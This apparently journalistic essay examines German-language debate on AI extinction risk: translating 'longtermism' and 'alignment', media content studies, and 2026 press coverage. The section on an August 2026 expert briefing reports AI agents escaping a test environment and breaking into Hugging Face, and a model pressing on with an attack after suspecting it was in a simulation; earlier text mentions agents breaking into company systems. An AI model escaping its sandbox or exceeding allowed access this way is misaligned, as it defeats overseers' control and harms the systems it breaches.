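Effective altruists have tried to translate their ideas more systematically. In 2022 Konstantin Pilz spent about ten hours a week for three months on a project to translate texts about longtermism into German. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and it is one of the main reasons effective altruists worry about human extinction. Pilz chose introductory articles, career advice and overviews of the largest risks, and hired translation services and a translator from the movement.

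The most important reason was press coverage. Pilz thought journalists would make fewer mistakes if they had good German texts to consult. A search of the German web for "Longtermism" at the time found two articles in major newspapers that described the idea as unrealistic and potentially dangerous, and no explanation from its supporters. Earlier, effective altruism's first organisers in Germany and Switzerland had found it hard to correct the impression that the movement simply meant the views of the philosopher Peter Singer, one of whose books was among the few already translated.

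Pilz also hoped that people would come across the ideas by chance, since most browse in their own language, and that groups would find it easier to talk to newcomers. Pilz, posting on the forum as "constructive", pointed out that the movement's texts are often in academic English, which non-native speakers take much longer to read. Pilz was most confident in the argument about the press and wanted more evidence for the others.

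By September 2022, none of the translations had been published, and some still needed proofreading. Pilz had come to think that German authors should write introductions from scratch, since they could use local examples and might develop ideas a translator would never think of.

A later project, a German version of utilitarianism.net, did reach the public. Stephan Daluegge announced it in June 2024, and it also appeared as a podcast. The site introduces utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges actions by how much they improve lives. It isn't about AI, but utilitarian reasoning supports the claim that losing all future generations would be enormously bad. The announcement got five points and no comments on the forum.

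### A prize for one word

Pilz expected the first German term for longtermism to stick, so it seemed worth choosing carefully. In *Contest*, a forum post, Pilz offered €50 for the best translation, and Simon Grimm added up to €200 for especially promising ideas. The suggestions ranged from *Langzeitismus*, which is literal but sounds odd in German, to *Giga-Generationen-Vertrag* ("giga-generation contract"). One participant consulted a German grandmother, who chose *Langfristigkeit* ("long-termness").

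A more substantial suggestion was that German already had a literature on the subject, since philosophers had written about *Zukunftsethik* ("ethics of the future") for decades. Hans Jonas argued for a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and Dieter Birnbacher developed a utilitarian version in 1988. Another participant replied that neither matched longtermism. Jonas wanted future people to exist and live decently, but did not demand that their lives be as good as possible, while Birnbacher's term would suggest that all longtermists were utilitarians. The objection is reasonable, but an imported word makes German readers less likely to connect the new debate with the old one.

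Moritz Hagemann won the €50 for *Zukunftsschutz* ("future protection"), which resembles *Klimaschutz*, the everyday word for climate protection. Pilz then tested it on 32 people in Germany (*Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"*, 2022). They gave *Zukunftsschutz* 4.4 out of 6 and "longtermism" 4.0. Asked whether it would be better to have no German name, they averaged 3.97, where 3.5 was neutral. With so few answers, that slight preference for having no German name could easily be chance.

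The test also favoured the winner, *Zukunftsschutz*, because the sample sentence defined longtermism as giving more priority to the *Schutz* (protection) of future generations. Pilz accepted this criticism. Some respondents thought the idea was about the environment, a misunderstanding that *Zukunftsschutz* would probably encourage. Pilz eventually kept "Longtermism" because *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* already used it and people who searched for the word would otherwise find only its critics.

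### Why "alignment" stays English

The same practical reason applies to "alignment". People who search for the English word find a huge literature, but they would find little under a new German word until enough authors adopted it. German usage is therefore mixed. The bookseller's blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the half-German *KI-Alignment*, and Linß uses the fully English *AI-Alignment*.

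Von Wendt's *Zielangleichung* shows why "alignment" is hard to translate. *Angleichung* means making two things more alike, such as wages in eastern and western Germany, and leaves open which of them has to change, whereas alignment is meant to change only the machine. Linß uses the verb *ausrichten* (to orient or line up) to explain the alignment problem, asking how people can orient AI in line with human interests. The verb works well in a sentence, but the noun *Ausrichtung* is vaguer on its own, because it can also mean a company's strategy or the hosting of a sports event.

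*Sicherheit* poses the opposite problem, because it is an ordinary word with too many meanings. English-speaking researchers distinguish safety, which protects people from a system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, although a model could be secure against theft and still ignore its instructions. When the bookseller calls Yudkowsky a pioneer of *KI-Sicherheitsforschung*, a reader could think he defends computers against hackers.

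It can even mean certainty. In the sentence where Linß reports that the takeover will certainly happen, the German for "certainly" is *mit Sicherheit*.

Writers can narrow the meaning of *Sicherheit* by adding another word or switching to English. Heil uses *Cybersicherheit* for the security rules in the EU's AI Act, while von Wendt uses the English term "AI Safety Community" for people worried about uncontrollable AI. Engineers have *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety), but that word suggests machinery such as lifts and boilers. The overlap between safety and security isn't always a disadvantage, since an AI like Sable would escape control partly by breaking into other computers. It mostly causes confusion when an organisation announces work on *KI-Sicherheit* without explaining what it wants to protect.

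### Does machine translation make German originals unnecessary?

Software has become much more useful for this work since Pilz's project. In 2022 Pilz compared a machine translation with one by a translator who used AI, and found the translator's version much better. Two years later, Daluegge still chose human narrators for the podcast on utilitarianism because AI voices were worse in German than in English.

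In February 2026 the website Buchdialoge announced 15-minute German podcasts on non-fiction books, generated with Google's NotebookLM. One is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so German speakers could listen to a summary seven months before KNA reviewed the German edition. The podcast and the review had different purposes and standards, so they are only a rough guide to progress.

Somebody still listens to every Buchdialoge episode and corrects it. Pilz had found that proofreading took the most time and required people who knew the subject. A biology article needed changes in most places because the translator had no background in the field. The slips in the Soares transcript suggest that this was still a problem in late 2025. Careful checking remains difficult, at least for small groups that depend on volunteers, even though translation has become easier.

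YouTube can also dub English videos into German automatically. Public view counts don't separate the languages, so it is unclear how many German speakers listen to the dubbed versions of videos about AI risk. If dubbing becomes good enough, German outlets will have less reason to translate interviews that viewers can already hear in German on the original channel.

Automatically translated English texts are a weaker substitute for German material that has no English original. Von Wendt told Heil he was glad that Germany had apparently failed to get models such as GPT-4 exempted from the AI Act, and he answered Lobo's attack on people who warn about extinction. An American author would have little reason to write about either.

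### From German into English

Von Wendt also writes in English for LessWrong, and some of that work is not on his German blog. He told Heil that the subject was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain, while hardly anyone in Germany took it seriously. An English text could therefore reach more people who could criticise his scenarios or build on them.

He translated *Virtua* himself, but Mühlhoff, a critic of the AI industry, found a publisher for an English edition of his book. Reclam published *AI and the New Fascism* in German in 2025, and Pluto Press in London released it in English on 20 November 2026. Two books are too few to support a general rule, especially as one is a novel and the other is political non-fiction.

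Some German authors write in English. Jobst Landgrebe, a German entrepreneur, wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* with the philosopher Barry Smith. Buchdialoge offers an AI-generated episode summarizing the book as a counterweight to Yudkowsky and Soares, so German listeners can hear a German author's objections by way of an English book.

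## Do data protection and ethics really dominate the German debate on AI?

Researchers who counted what German newspapers and news sites publish about AI found that business is the most common topic, opportunities come up more often than risks, and ethics takes up a small share. People often assume that Germans discuss AI mainly in terms of data protection and ethics, and that this leaves little room for the question of whether AI could escape human control. That assumption is wrong for the press, but it fits commissions, regulators and campaign groups better, because many of them exist to protect rights or personal data.

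### A third of the coverage is about business

The most detailed count comes from the Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence (MeMo:KI), a research project on German media coverage and public opinion. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) analysed 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021. The articles came from the newspapers, news sites and computer magazines with the largest market shares, and all mentioned AI in the headline or introduction.

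Their method was topic modelling. Software looks for groups of words that appear together unusually often and estimates how much of each article each group accounts for. The researchers then read typical articles and gave the groups names. They arrived at 25 topics, which they sorted into six perspectives. Adding up the topics' shares gives these totals:

| Perspective | Examples of topics | Share of coverage |
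|---|---|---|
| Economy | Trade fairs, company news, investment, smart products | 32% |
| Science | Universities, research centres, medicine | 18% |
| Politics | Regulation, international competition, the military | 15% |
| Arts and culture | AI in fiction, exhibitions, games | 11% |
| Ethics and society | Ethics, social media, the future of AI | 10% |
| Technology | Robotics, how AI works | 10% |

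The remaining 4% belongs to a group of words that the researchers could not interpret.

Data protection is not among the 25 topics. Articles about it probably fell under "Guidelines & Regulation" (4.2%) or "Ethics" (3.8%), along with much else. A topic model can miss a subject that many articles mention briefly but few focus on, so these figures may understate how often journalists mentioned data protection. But evidently little of their coverage was mainly about it.

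The topic closest to existential risk is "Future AI", which covers both utopias and dystopias. It accounts for 2.7% of the coverage, the equivalent of about 136 articles, or one per outlet per year across 34 outlets and four years. AI in fiction received more coverage, at 4.2%.

Coverage depended heavily on events. It rose from 194 articles in the first quarter of 2018 to around 350 a quarter after the government published its AI strategy that November. It fell when the pandemic began and recovered in 2021, when the EU was discussing its AI Act. Regional newspapers cut back most, to between a fifth and a third of their peak. People who read only a regional paper and didn't look for AI news would have seen very little of any of these topics.

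The project has continued to track 34 outlets every month since 2021. According to MeMo:KI's *Media analysis*, an undated summary, coverage in recent years has focused on the economy, especially efficiency gains, and reports on opportunities have outnumbered those on risks. The coders assign each article to only one category, based on its title and opening. A report on a bank's new chatbot would therefore count as business even if its last three paragraphs discussed customers' privacy. This method probably makes ethics and data protection look somewhat rarer than they are.

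### Twice as many opportunities as risks

An earlier study, *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* ("how Germany writes about algorithms", Fischer and Puschmann 2021), covers a much longer period, from 2005 to 2020. It also used topic modelling, on more than 16,000 items from leading media and specialist blogs. Business made up 42.5%, social and political subjects 31.5%, and technology 26%. The 31.5% includes politics, which the Opinion Monitor counts separately from ethics and society (10%). The Opinion Monitor's two categories together come to 25%.

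Fischer and Puschmann also had people classify a random sample of 300 texts and 1,000 tweets by hand, because software can't easily detect whether an article presents AI as a promise or a threat. Texts that described opportunities were more than twice as common as texts that described risks. The opportunities were mostly economic progress and efficiency. The risks included the public's poor understanding of AI, a lack of transparency and too little oversight. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Medialer Diskurs über Algorithmen mit blinden Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* (2021), the press release on the study, also mentions conflicts over data protection.

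A third of the texts made specific recommendations. Most were about teaching people to understand AI, and far fewer were about supervising or regulating it. The German press of those years therefore seems less preoccupied with rules than its reputation suggests.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, published the study as part of a project called "Ethics of Algorithms". It wanted the media to discuss the common good more, and the Opinion Monitor's researchers wanted something similar, so both had a reason to call any amount of ethical coverage too small. But other researchers found that the economy also came first in British, American and Dutch news, so the German pattern is unlikely to be due to who did the counting.

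### Did ChatGPT change the subject?

Meißner's *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'* covers the first months of reporting after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. It is based on a manual count of 560 articles that major German online news outlets published between November 2022 and April 2023. The opportunity they mentioned most was that AI could automate or support creative work, and the leading risk was fake content. Opportunities again outnumbered risks, industry voices clearly dominated, and the remedies journalists mentioned most were technical.

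Data protection and loss of control both had a good chance of leading that list of risks. The open letter calling for a pause came out in March 2023, and at the end of that month Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country. Fake content still led the list. The study period ended before the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, so the study can't show how German media treated the warning at its most prominent.

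In a larger study, *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (2025), Grittmann, Brink and Kann examined 2,217 articles from nine widely read print and online outlets, published from December 2022 to November 2023. They combined four methods, including a manual count, to find out how journalists deal with social justice. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, a foundation close to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, published the results. According to the foundation's *Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), events and people from technology companies dominate the coverage. When journalists mention social consequences, they tend to do so superficially, in keywords.

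*Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a separate analysis by Brink and Grittmann, closely examines what about 600 articles said about social inequality. It covers the same period and number of outlets, so the articles probably come from the same collection. If so, more than a quarter of the coverage touched on social consequences, and the complaint is more about depth than quantity.

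### Who gets to speak

Ethics has a stronger position if one counts speakers instead of topics. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers 905 articles on text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out people's names, and a coder then recorded who each quoted person was and what kind of knowledge they contributed.

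Of the 1,247 speakers, 30.1% came from business, 29.8% from science and only 12% from politics. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, but most people appeared only once. Business and science were nearly tied, whereas Meißner found that industry dominated. Meißner covered a shorter period and online outlets, which may explain part of the difference. In Austria, *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) examined news about the risks of automation, AI and robots. Lüders and colleagues cite it as an exception to earlier research, most of which found that business led the debate.

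Lüders and colleagues then looked only at speakers with some expertise in language models. The largest group, 41%, knew how to build them. Another 25% offered moral expertise, meaning they assessed the technology's consequences, and 20% could explain scientifically how it works. German readers thus heard more often from people who judged AI than from people who explained it, which is the best support in any of the counts for the idea that Germans like to moralise about AI.

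The support is limited, though, because the moral category is broad. About half the people in it were scientists, and the rest included the American novelist John Grisham and Ramona Pop, who heads the federation of German consumer organisations. It could also have included someone who warned that language models might lead to human extinction. The coders also agreed less about expertise than about simpler facts, and the researchers draw only tentative conclusions from the expertise coding.

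The open letter does seem to have changed whom journalists quoted. Until then, they had mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or felt its effects, such as teachers. In April 2023, developers made up 35% of the speakers and moral experts 18%, while users fell to 15%. The change didn't last, though moral experts became prominent again from July to September, when they outnumbered the other kinds of expert. Lüders and colleagues knew of no event that would explain this.

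### Swiss, German, British and American newspapers

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries. The German-language ones are the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild* from Germany, and the *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick* from Switzerland. A search for articles on AI from November 2020 to November 2022 produced 2,594 results, of which 1,588 presented AI from a recognisable angle, or frame.

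Eleven coders assigned the frames by hand. Progress was the most common (35.5%), followed by scientific uncertainty (16%) and economic consequences (13.1%). Ethics and morality was the rarest of the six frames, and it also came last when the researchers repeated the analysis with software. The two methods gave different results for tone: the coders found mostly favourable views of progress, and the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The coders' result is more believable because they could understand the context.

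The frames don't correspond exactly to the topics in the belief about Germany. Zai and colleagues counted worries about privacy as the negative side of progress, not as ethics, so a low figure for ethics doesn't prove that data protection was rare. They put the possibility that AI might overpower or exterminate people in a frame called "boon and bane", together with euphoric predictions of a new age. They also report the four countries together, so readers can't tell whether German and Swiss papers differ from British and American ones.

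### AI as a race

*AI in the German Media* (2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich and Aarhus University, is a close reading of four years of newspaper coverage rather than a count. The researchers distinguish between two ways of writing about AI. "AI-in-particular" is a system already in use in a specific place, such as a hospital. "AI-in-general" is a promising future technology that countries are racing to develop. The researchers argue that this race is a constant background even in stories about particular systems.

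Data protection usually concerns particular uses of AI, where someone holds another person's data. The warning about extinction concerns AI in general, so it competes for attention mostly with the story of an international AI race. A reader who has come to believe that Germany must catch up with the United States and China may find a call for every country to stop developing AI harder to accept than a call to protect patients' records.

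### The European figure is mostly British

An international comparison of news articles seems to contradict the idea that Europeans worry more about rights and Americans more about existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the negative effects of AI in each article and sorted them into categories. Among articles that reported such effects, 9.0% of the European ones mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.7% of the North American ones. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 34.3% of the European articles and 32.9% of the North American ones.

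These figures provide almost no evidence about German-language media, because the researchers collected only articles in English. Only 253 came from Germany, presumably from the English services of German outlets, and none came from Austria or Switzerland. Of the 7,081 European articles, 87% came from the United Kingdom and Ireland. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, which may have raised the European figure.

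The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly described "existential threats" with the text for a different category, about unequal access to AI. The model apparently relied on the category's name, since it found 95% of the existential risks that two people had identified in a test sample. But a quarter of the items it labelled existential were something else, and errors of that size could account for part of a gap of 2.3 percentage points. A later paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compares six countries, but not Germany.

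### Commissions and authorities

Ethics and data protection are much better established in official debate. In 2018 the German government appointed a Data Ethics Commission of 16 experts, two of whom were data protection commissioners. In October 2019 the commission proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with no special rules for harmless systems and a ban on the most dangerous. The EU's AI Act later adopted a similar approach with fewer levels.

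The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the government, published its long opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("human and machine") on 20 March 2023, two days before the date of the open letter. The opinion dealt with medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Its guiding question was whether AI expands or reduces people's ability to act for themselves, and the council insisted that machines must not replace people as responsible decision-makers. In this sense, a social worker who stops questioning a program's recommendations has already lost control. The council and von Wendt both worry that people will lose the power to decide, but they imagine this happening in very different ways.

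Germany has 18 data protection authorities, at least one per state, and they can do more than advise. After the Italian decision on ChatGPT, several sent OpenAI lists of questions about how it handled personal data. In May 2024 their joint conference issued guidance on using AI lawfully. In June 2025 Berlin's commissioner reported the Chinese company DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China.

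This difference in powers may explain much of the belief that data protection and ethics dominate the German debate. A complaint about personal data leads to an inquiry, a deadline and perhaps a court case, and journalists can report on each step. No German authority has a comparable power to stop a company from building superintelligence, and the European Commission is responsible for supervising the most powerful models. People who deal with AI at work also encounter data protection constantly in training sessions and approval forms, regardless of what their newspaper covers.

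AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, investigates automated decisions that affect people's lives. In 2020, it and the Bertelsmann Stiftung documented more than 100 uses of automated decision-making in 16 European countries. *Algorithmen im schweizerischen öffentlichen Diskurs* (Attinger, Fahrni and colleagues, 2022), a study of the Swiss public debate commissioned by AlgorithmWatch's Swiss sister organisation, names discrimination and a lack of transparency as risks of algorithms. Civil-society groups like these were established well before PauseAI Germany entered the lobby register in 2026, and some of their allies consider talk of extinction a distraction.

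Ministries, however, have often emphasised economic concerns, which have competed strongly with ethics even in official debate. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour produced the 2018 AI strategy. In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) compared the government's view of the future with articles in four newspapers. They found that the government presented AI as a way for Germany to keep its industrial strength, and that the newspapers largely adopted this view, though they sometimes exposed and criticised it.

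### What people had on their minds

If ethics dominated the debate, ordinary people should think of it when someone mentions AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, tested this in 15 surveys of 14,988 adult internet users in Germany between May 2020 and April 2021. They asked people which AI-related issues had recently concerned them most and let them give up to three answers in their own words. An open question is a good test because it doesn't prompt people to mention ethics.

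Of the respondents, 51.4% said that no such issue had concerned them, and 41.5% named at least one. Of those who named an issue, two-thirds mentioned a specific use, most often self-driving cars and other transport, and 15.2% (about 6% of all respondents) mentioned an ethical issue.

The most common ethical concern was control, meaning whether people can or need to control AI. Surveillance came second, and fairness, accountability and transparency, which many official guidelines emphasize, came last. The public's idea of AI ethics was therefore a little closer to von Wendt's subject than the commissions' idea was, although a one-word answer like "control" could refer to an AI that people can no longer control or just to stricter inspections.

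People who named an ethical issue were about 0.3 points more inclined to avoid AI on a five-point scale, and very slightly more willing to speak about it in public. The surveys can't show which came first, and people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to think of an ethical issue.

### What nobody has counted yet

None of these studies gives a separate figure for coverage of human extinction or loss of control in German-language media. A researcher could produce one fairly easily by searching newspaper archives for words such as *Kontrollverlust* and *Auslöschung*, then reading the results to remove articles that aren't about AI.

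The counts also cover mainly newspapers and written online news. They leave out podcasts such as *Lanz + Precht*, talk shows and YouTube, where much of the German discussion of existential risk takes place.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. The Karlsruhe count stops on 1 April 2024 and the worldwide comparison in October 2024. *AI in the German Media* appeared in 2026, but it contains a close reading rather than shares of coverage. There seems to be no published breakdown of German coverage for 2025 or 2026, although the Opinion Monitor's monthly collection could provide one. Media critics at Übermedien described a wave of articles on AI risk in October 2026, but nobody has yet measured its size. Coverage of AI followed events closely in earlier years, so the AI agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026 may well have pushed loss of control's share of coverage above 2.7%, the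 combined share of all visions of the future before ChatGPT.

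## How have newspapers, scientists, politicians and the public responded?

In September 2026, German-language newspapers and news sites ran a series of articles on whether AI could wipe out humanity. The warnings that prompted them came mostly from people at American AI companies. German researchers who had briefed journalists a few weeks earlier were calmer and talked mainly about existing systems. Karl Lauterbach, a former federal health minister, warned about terrorists using AI rather than about AI escaping control. The public's view is harder to judge, but few people have joined protests.

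### An American resignation in the local paper

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that no other human activity was as dangerous as building superintelligent AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had shaken the world by publicly acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade.

German local papers carried the story the next morning. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Forscher* (2026) appeared in Koblenz at 9:13, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI-Forscher* near the North Sea coast a minute later. The headline and introduction were identical because both papers had taken the text from the news agency dpa. The introduction described warnings from the "engine room" of AI. It reported that an Anthropic expert had resigned because the technology was too dangerous, and that OpenAI's head of research was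 also worried.

Agency reports bring the subject to readers of regional papers, which cut their AI coverage most during the pandemic. But if twenty papers print the same dpa report, only one newsroom has examined its claims, so counting articles would exaggerate the amount of independent reporting.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down deliberately so that AI did not slip out of control. Two days later, the Walsroder Zeitung, a small-town newspaper in Lower Saxony, covered the essay and Coxon's posts in an article titled *Wie könnte KI uns töten?* ("how could AI kill us?"). The article quotes Coxon as saying that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade and that the large AI companies are playing "with our lives". According to the newspaper, the Anthropic developer Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put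 the probability that AI would soon kill everyone at 10%.

That is only limited agreement. Coxon said AI *could* kill everyone, and someone who puts the chance at 10% accepts this while still expecting humanity to survive. Readers who missed the figure might have thought both men were predicting human extinction.

The Walsroder Zeitung then describes the scenarios that insiders fear, starting with cyberattacks. It cites an open letter from August in which more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called on institutions to prepare for far more of them. People would carry out many of these attacks using AI. Such attacks are a serious danger, but encrypting a hospital's computers is far less serious than human extinction, and the signatories were asking for better defences, not warning of extinction.

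The paper also mentions a July appeal that is closer to the headline. In it, 1,386 AI industry employees urged the American government to work internationally on controlling automated AI systems.

### The Stuttgart and Cologne articles

Many people see only the headline and introduction of an online article, so these have their own influence. Markus Brauer, who writes on science for the Stuttgarter Zeitung, published two articles on the subject within a week. The first, on 12 September, also ran in the Schwarzwälder Bote, a Black Forest paper, under the headline *Kann KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* ("Can AI wipe out humanity?"), which continues "and if so, when and how?"

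Brauer begins with the new warnings accompanying AI's rapid development. The introduction mentions only one person, an unnamed expert who warns that people could stand in the way of AI and its goals, a brief version of the argument from instrumental goals. The dateline is Tokyo, so the expert was probably not addressing a German audience.

Six days later, Brauer took up the opposite view in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Diese konkreten Gefahren drohen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* ("these are the concrete dangers of AI"), asking whether doomsday scenarios divert attention from the real dangers. The dateline this time is Berlin and San Francisco. Brauer writes that some leading thinkers warn of a total loss of control, while others regard images of the apocalypse as science fiction. The headline suggests which way the article's promised assessment leans, because "concrete" dangers make extinction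 sound vague by comparison. The paper also filed the piece under the topic "terrorist attack", among others, which points towards harm that people do with AI.

The two articles gave both sides, but they appeared a week apart. Someone who read only the first might have come away alarmed, while someone who read only the second might have thought the alarm was a distraction. A danger that isn't "concrete" may be imaginary, or it may come from a machine that nobody has built yet.

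Schmitz's *Fünf Szenarien, wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte*, in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, presents a researcher's five possible routes to disaster. The words above the headline, "paperclips could be enough", refer to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, so at least one route comes from the English-language literature. The article adds a local connection by noting that the researcher agrees with a politician from Cologne. The introduction names neither, but the politician is probably Lauterbach, whose constituency includes part of the city and whom the newspaper interviewed in the same month.

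The Swiss news site watson listed six scenarios in *Wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte*. People often dismiss the idea because they can't imagine how software could kill anyone, and lists like this help them imagine it. But like von Wendt's failure stories, they don't show how likely the scenarios are.

### From "how" to "why are they telling us this?"

The national media followed much the same course as Brauer. On 14 September, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reported that more and more developers were warning of extinction and that other experts thought the warnings were exaggerated. It linked the new urgency to several incidents in which AI software had acted on its own. After these incidents, it reported, even Amodei and Sam Altman wanted a pause.

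Two days later, ntv published *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026) ("How could a super-AI wipe out humanity?"). By 1 October the news channel had turned to the motives behind such warnings. In *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, Stoppel (2026) asks why AI companies, of all people, are warning of the apocalypse. Stoppel introduces the phenomenon as "doom trolling" and reports that critics suspect the warnings are calculated and have little to do with genuine worry. The mood had therefore already begun to change when the podcasts took up the same suspicion a week later.

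The change is understandable, because a newspaper that has already explained the scenarios needs a new angle, and the motives of rich men in California make a better story than another list of them. A report that began with Yoshua Bengio, who has no AI model to sell, would have been harder to turn into a story about marketing.

### Does the press use the German outlets?

The Walsroder Zeitung names only an American company's chief executive, one of its developers and a former employee in its account of the September warnings. Its links lead to Amodei's website, posts on X and the American employees' appeal. A journalist who can read these does not need a German blog or YouTube channel to explain them.

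Months earlier, in February, the business daily Handelsblatt (2026) interviewed Stuart Russell, whose idea of the forgotten variable von Wendt uses in his own argument. Russell recalled that he had once assumed researchers would find ways to prevent the risks as soon as these became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, he had time to think about where the field was heading. He saw no real roadmap to AI that equals people in every respect, but he saw that one might emerge. He then began to ask what would happen if researchers succeeded, and how people would keep control.

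The *Stuttgarter Zeitung*'s July article *Kann KI-Entwicklung einen Hiroshima-Effekt auslösen?* is based on a warning from the British foreign secretary, who thought humanity was in danger, called for rapid regulation and was reminded of the first atomic bomb.

German campaigners did get into the papers that autumn, but as protesters. The Walsroder Zeitung told the story of PauseAI's Benjamin Schmidt when it reported on a rally. Editors apparently turn to Americans, not Germans, when they want to know whether AI is dangerous. Von Wendt's longest published argument in German appeared in a technology-assessment journal, which few newspaper readers will see.

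This limits what the dedicated German outlets can claim. The wave of coverage in September would probably have looked much the same without them.

### What researchers told journalists in August

The Science Media Center, a non-profit in Cologne, puts journalists in touch with experts, including German scientists, when research makes headlines. On 25 August 2026, it held an online briefing on large language models. The month before, AI agents that were supposed to solve test problems had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

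The transcript, Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), is machine-generated and carries a warning that it contains errors. Its errors include "Herr Galpin" for the panellist Jonas Geiping and *Väter* (fathers) for *Filter* (safety filters). It is reliable enough for the speakers' arguments but not for their exact words.

The moderator first asked Kristian Kersting, professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, whether people were right to worry that language models could greatly harm society. He answered that the debate needed neither euphoria nor alarmism. The same ability that helps a layperson understand medicine or write a program can help someone else write malware. He also reminded the journalists that AI companies planning to go public have an interest in seeming powerful.

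Kersting disliked the word "escape" because it suggests a prisoner who knows he is in prison. He said the developers had also turned many safety measures down. If a car in a crash test broke through the wall and hit a spectator, he argued, people would ask who had built the wall rather than marvel at the car's capability.

Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, partly disagreed. The test environment could have been more secure, he said, but six months earlier nobody had thought that a model could break out of it. The newer models could search for weaknesses for days or weeks, which older ones could not. If he is right, Kersting's comparison leaves out the important fact that the test environment had been secure enough for older models.

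Geiping also explained why alignment is difficult. If someone tells a model to solve a task without going online, it should understand what they mean and not look for a way around the restriction. But developers can't write such a rule into the model. They train it on many examples of good behaviour and hope it will behave well in new situations. They also reward it for solving problems. He described a British government test in which a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, then noticed that its surroundings looked like the real internet, and carried on with its attack because it could earn points.

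Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, thought that nobody could make a model safe for everyone in every situation. A model that works well for her might not be safe for a child or in another language. Her research has found that safety filters make more mistakes with certain groups and languages, so making a system "safe" can also make it useless to them. Researchers can still measure gender bias in the best models, and people who speak dialect get worse results. She thought the danger came from combining capability with a particular use, such as giving a model internet access and thousands of tools, rather than from capability alone.

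### The question about losing control

The moderator asked the panel how likely a loss of control was and what it would look like. Nobody asked about human extinction, though she ran out of time to ask all the journalists' questions.

Geiping gave no probability. He said that, in practical terms, people would "lose" a model if it copied itself to a rented server somewhere on the internet. Nobody had lost one yet, but he called it a question for the coming year. This idea of losing control is much narrower than von Wendt's, since people might still find the copy and delete it, but it describes something researchers could observe.

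When Geiping added that the models had been "motivated" to solve their tasks, Kersting interrupted to say that motivation implies self-interest and some kind of self-awareness, and that models have neither. Geiping replied that the word hardly mattered. He said getting online was only an "instrumental goal", a step that helped the model solve its task.

That is von Wendt's central concept, described here by a researcher who, unlike von Wendt, doesn't sell thrillers. It also answers Eva Wolfangel's doubt about where a machine would get a motivation of its own. It doesn't establish the rest of von Wendt's argument, because a model that goes online to cheat in a test may not try to stop people from switching it off. Geiping was fairly relaxed. He said the break-in was probably a crime, but that as far as he knew none of the recent cases had done any damage, and that better monitoring could solve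 such problems.

Kersting offered a different reassurance. He said a model that knows how to make a weapon has no arms or legs to build it with, just as a model that can explain how to bake a pizza has no oven to bake it in. This is a good argument about an AI acting alone, but a poor one if the AI is helping a person who has a laboratory.

He also complained that Germans talk far too much about risks, like "84 million national coaches" who comment from the touchline instead of playing. The available counts of press coverage don't support this, since opportunities appeared more often than risks, but the counts end before the events of 2026.

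### Other German researchers

The Science Media Center had already addressed the larger question in *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?*, its briefing of 1 December 2023. That title included superintelligence and alignment, and Kersting was on that panel too. By 2026 the models were far more capable, but the title mentioned only what came next for language models. The new incidents had given journalists something specific to ask about.

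Some German institutions treat the fear of losing control mainly as a misunderstanding. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a national network of AI experts, compared how different groups picture AI with general human-level abilities. It described companies' definitions as mostly driven by marketing. For society at large, it listed fears of losing control next to the phrase "fiction instead of facts". That phrase may fit people who know AI from films, but not Russell or Bengio, who reached the same fear through research.

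*Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), takes human control more seriously. It argues that building ever more powerful models is not enough, and that AI has to be part of a system that takes account of physical consequences, laws and social values. It relies on rules such as the EU's AI Act to secure responsibility and human control. Such rules work as long as people can enforce them, and von Wendt worries about a system on which people no longer could.

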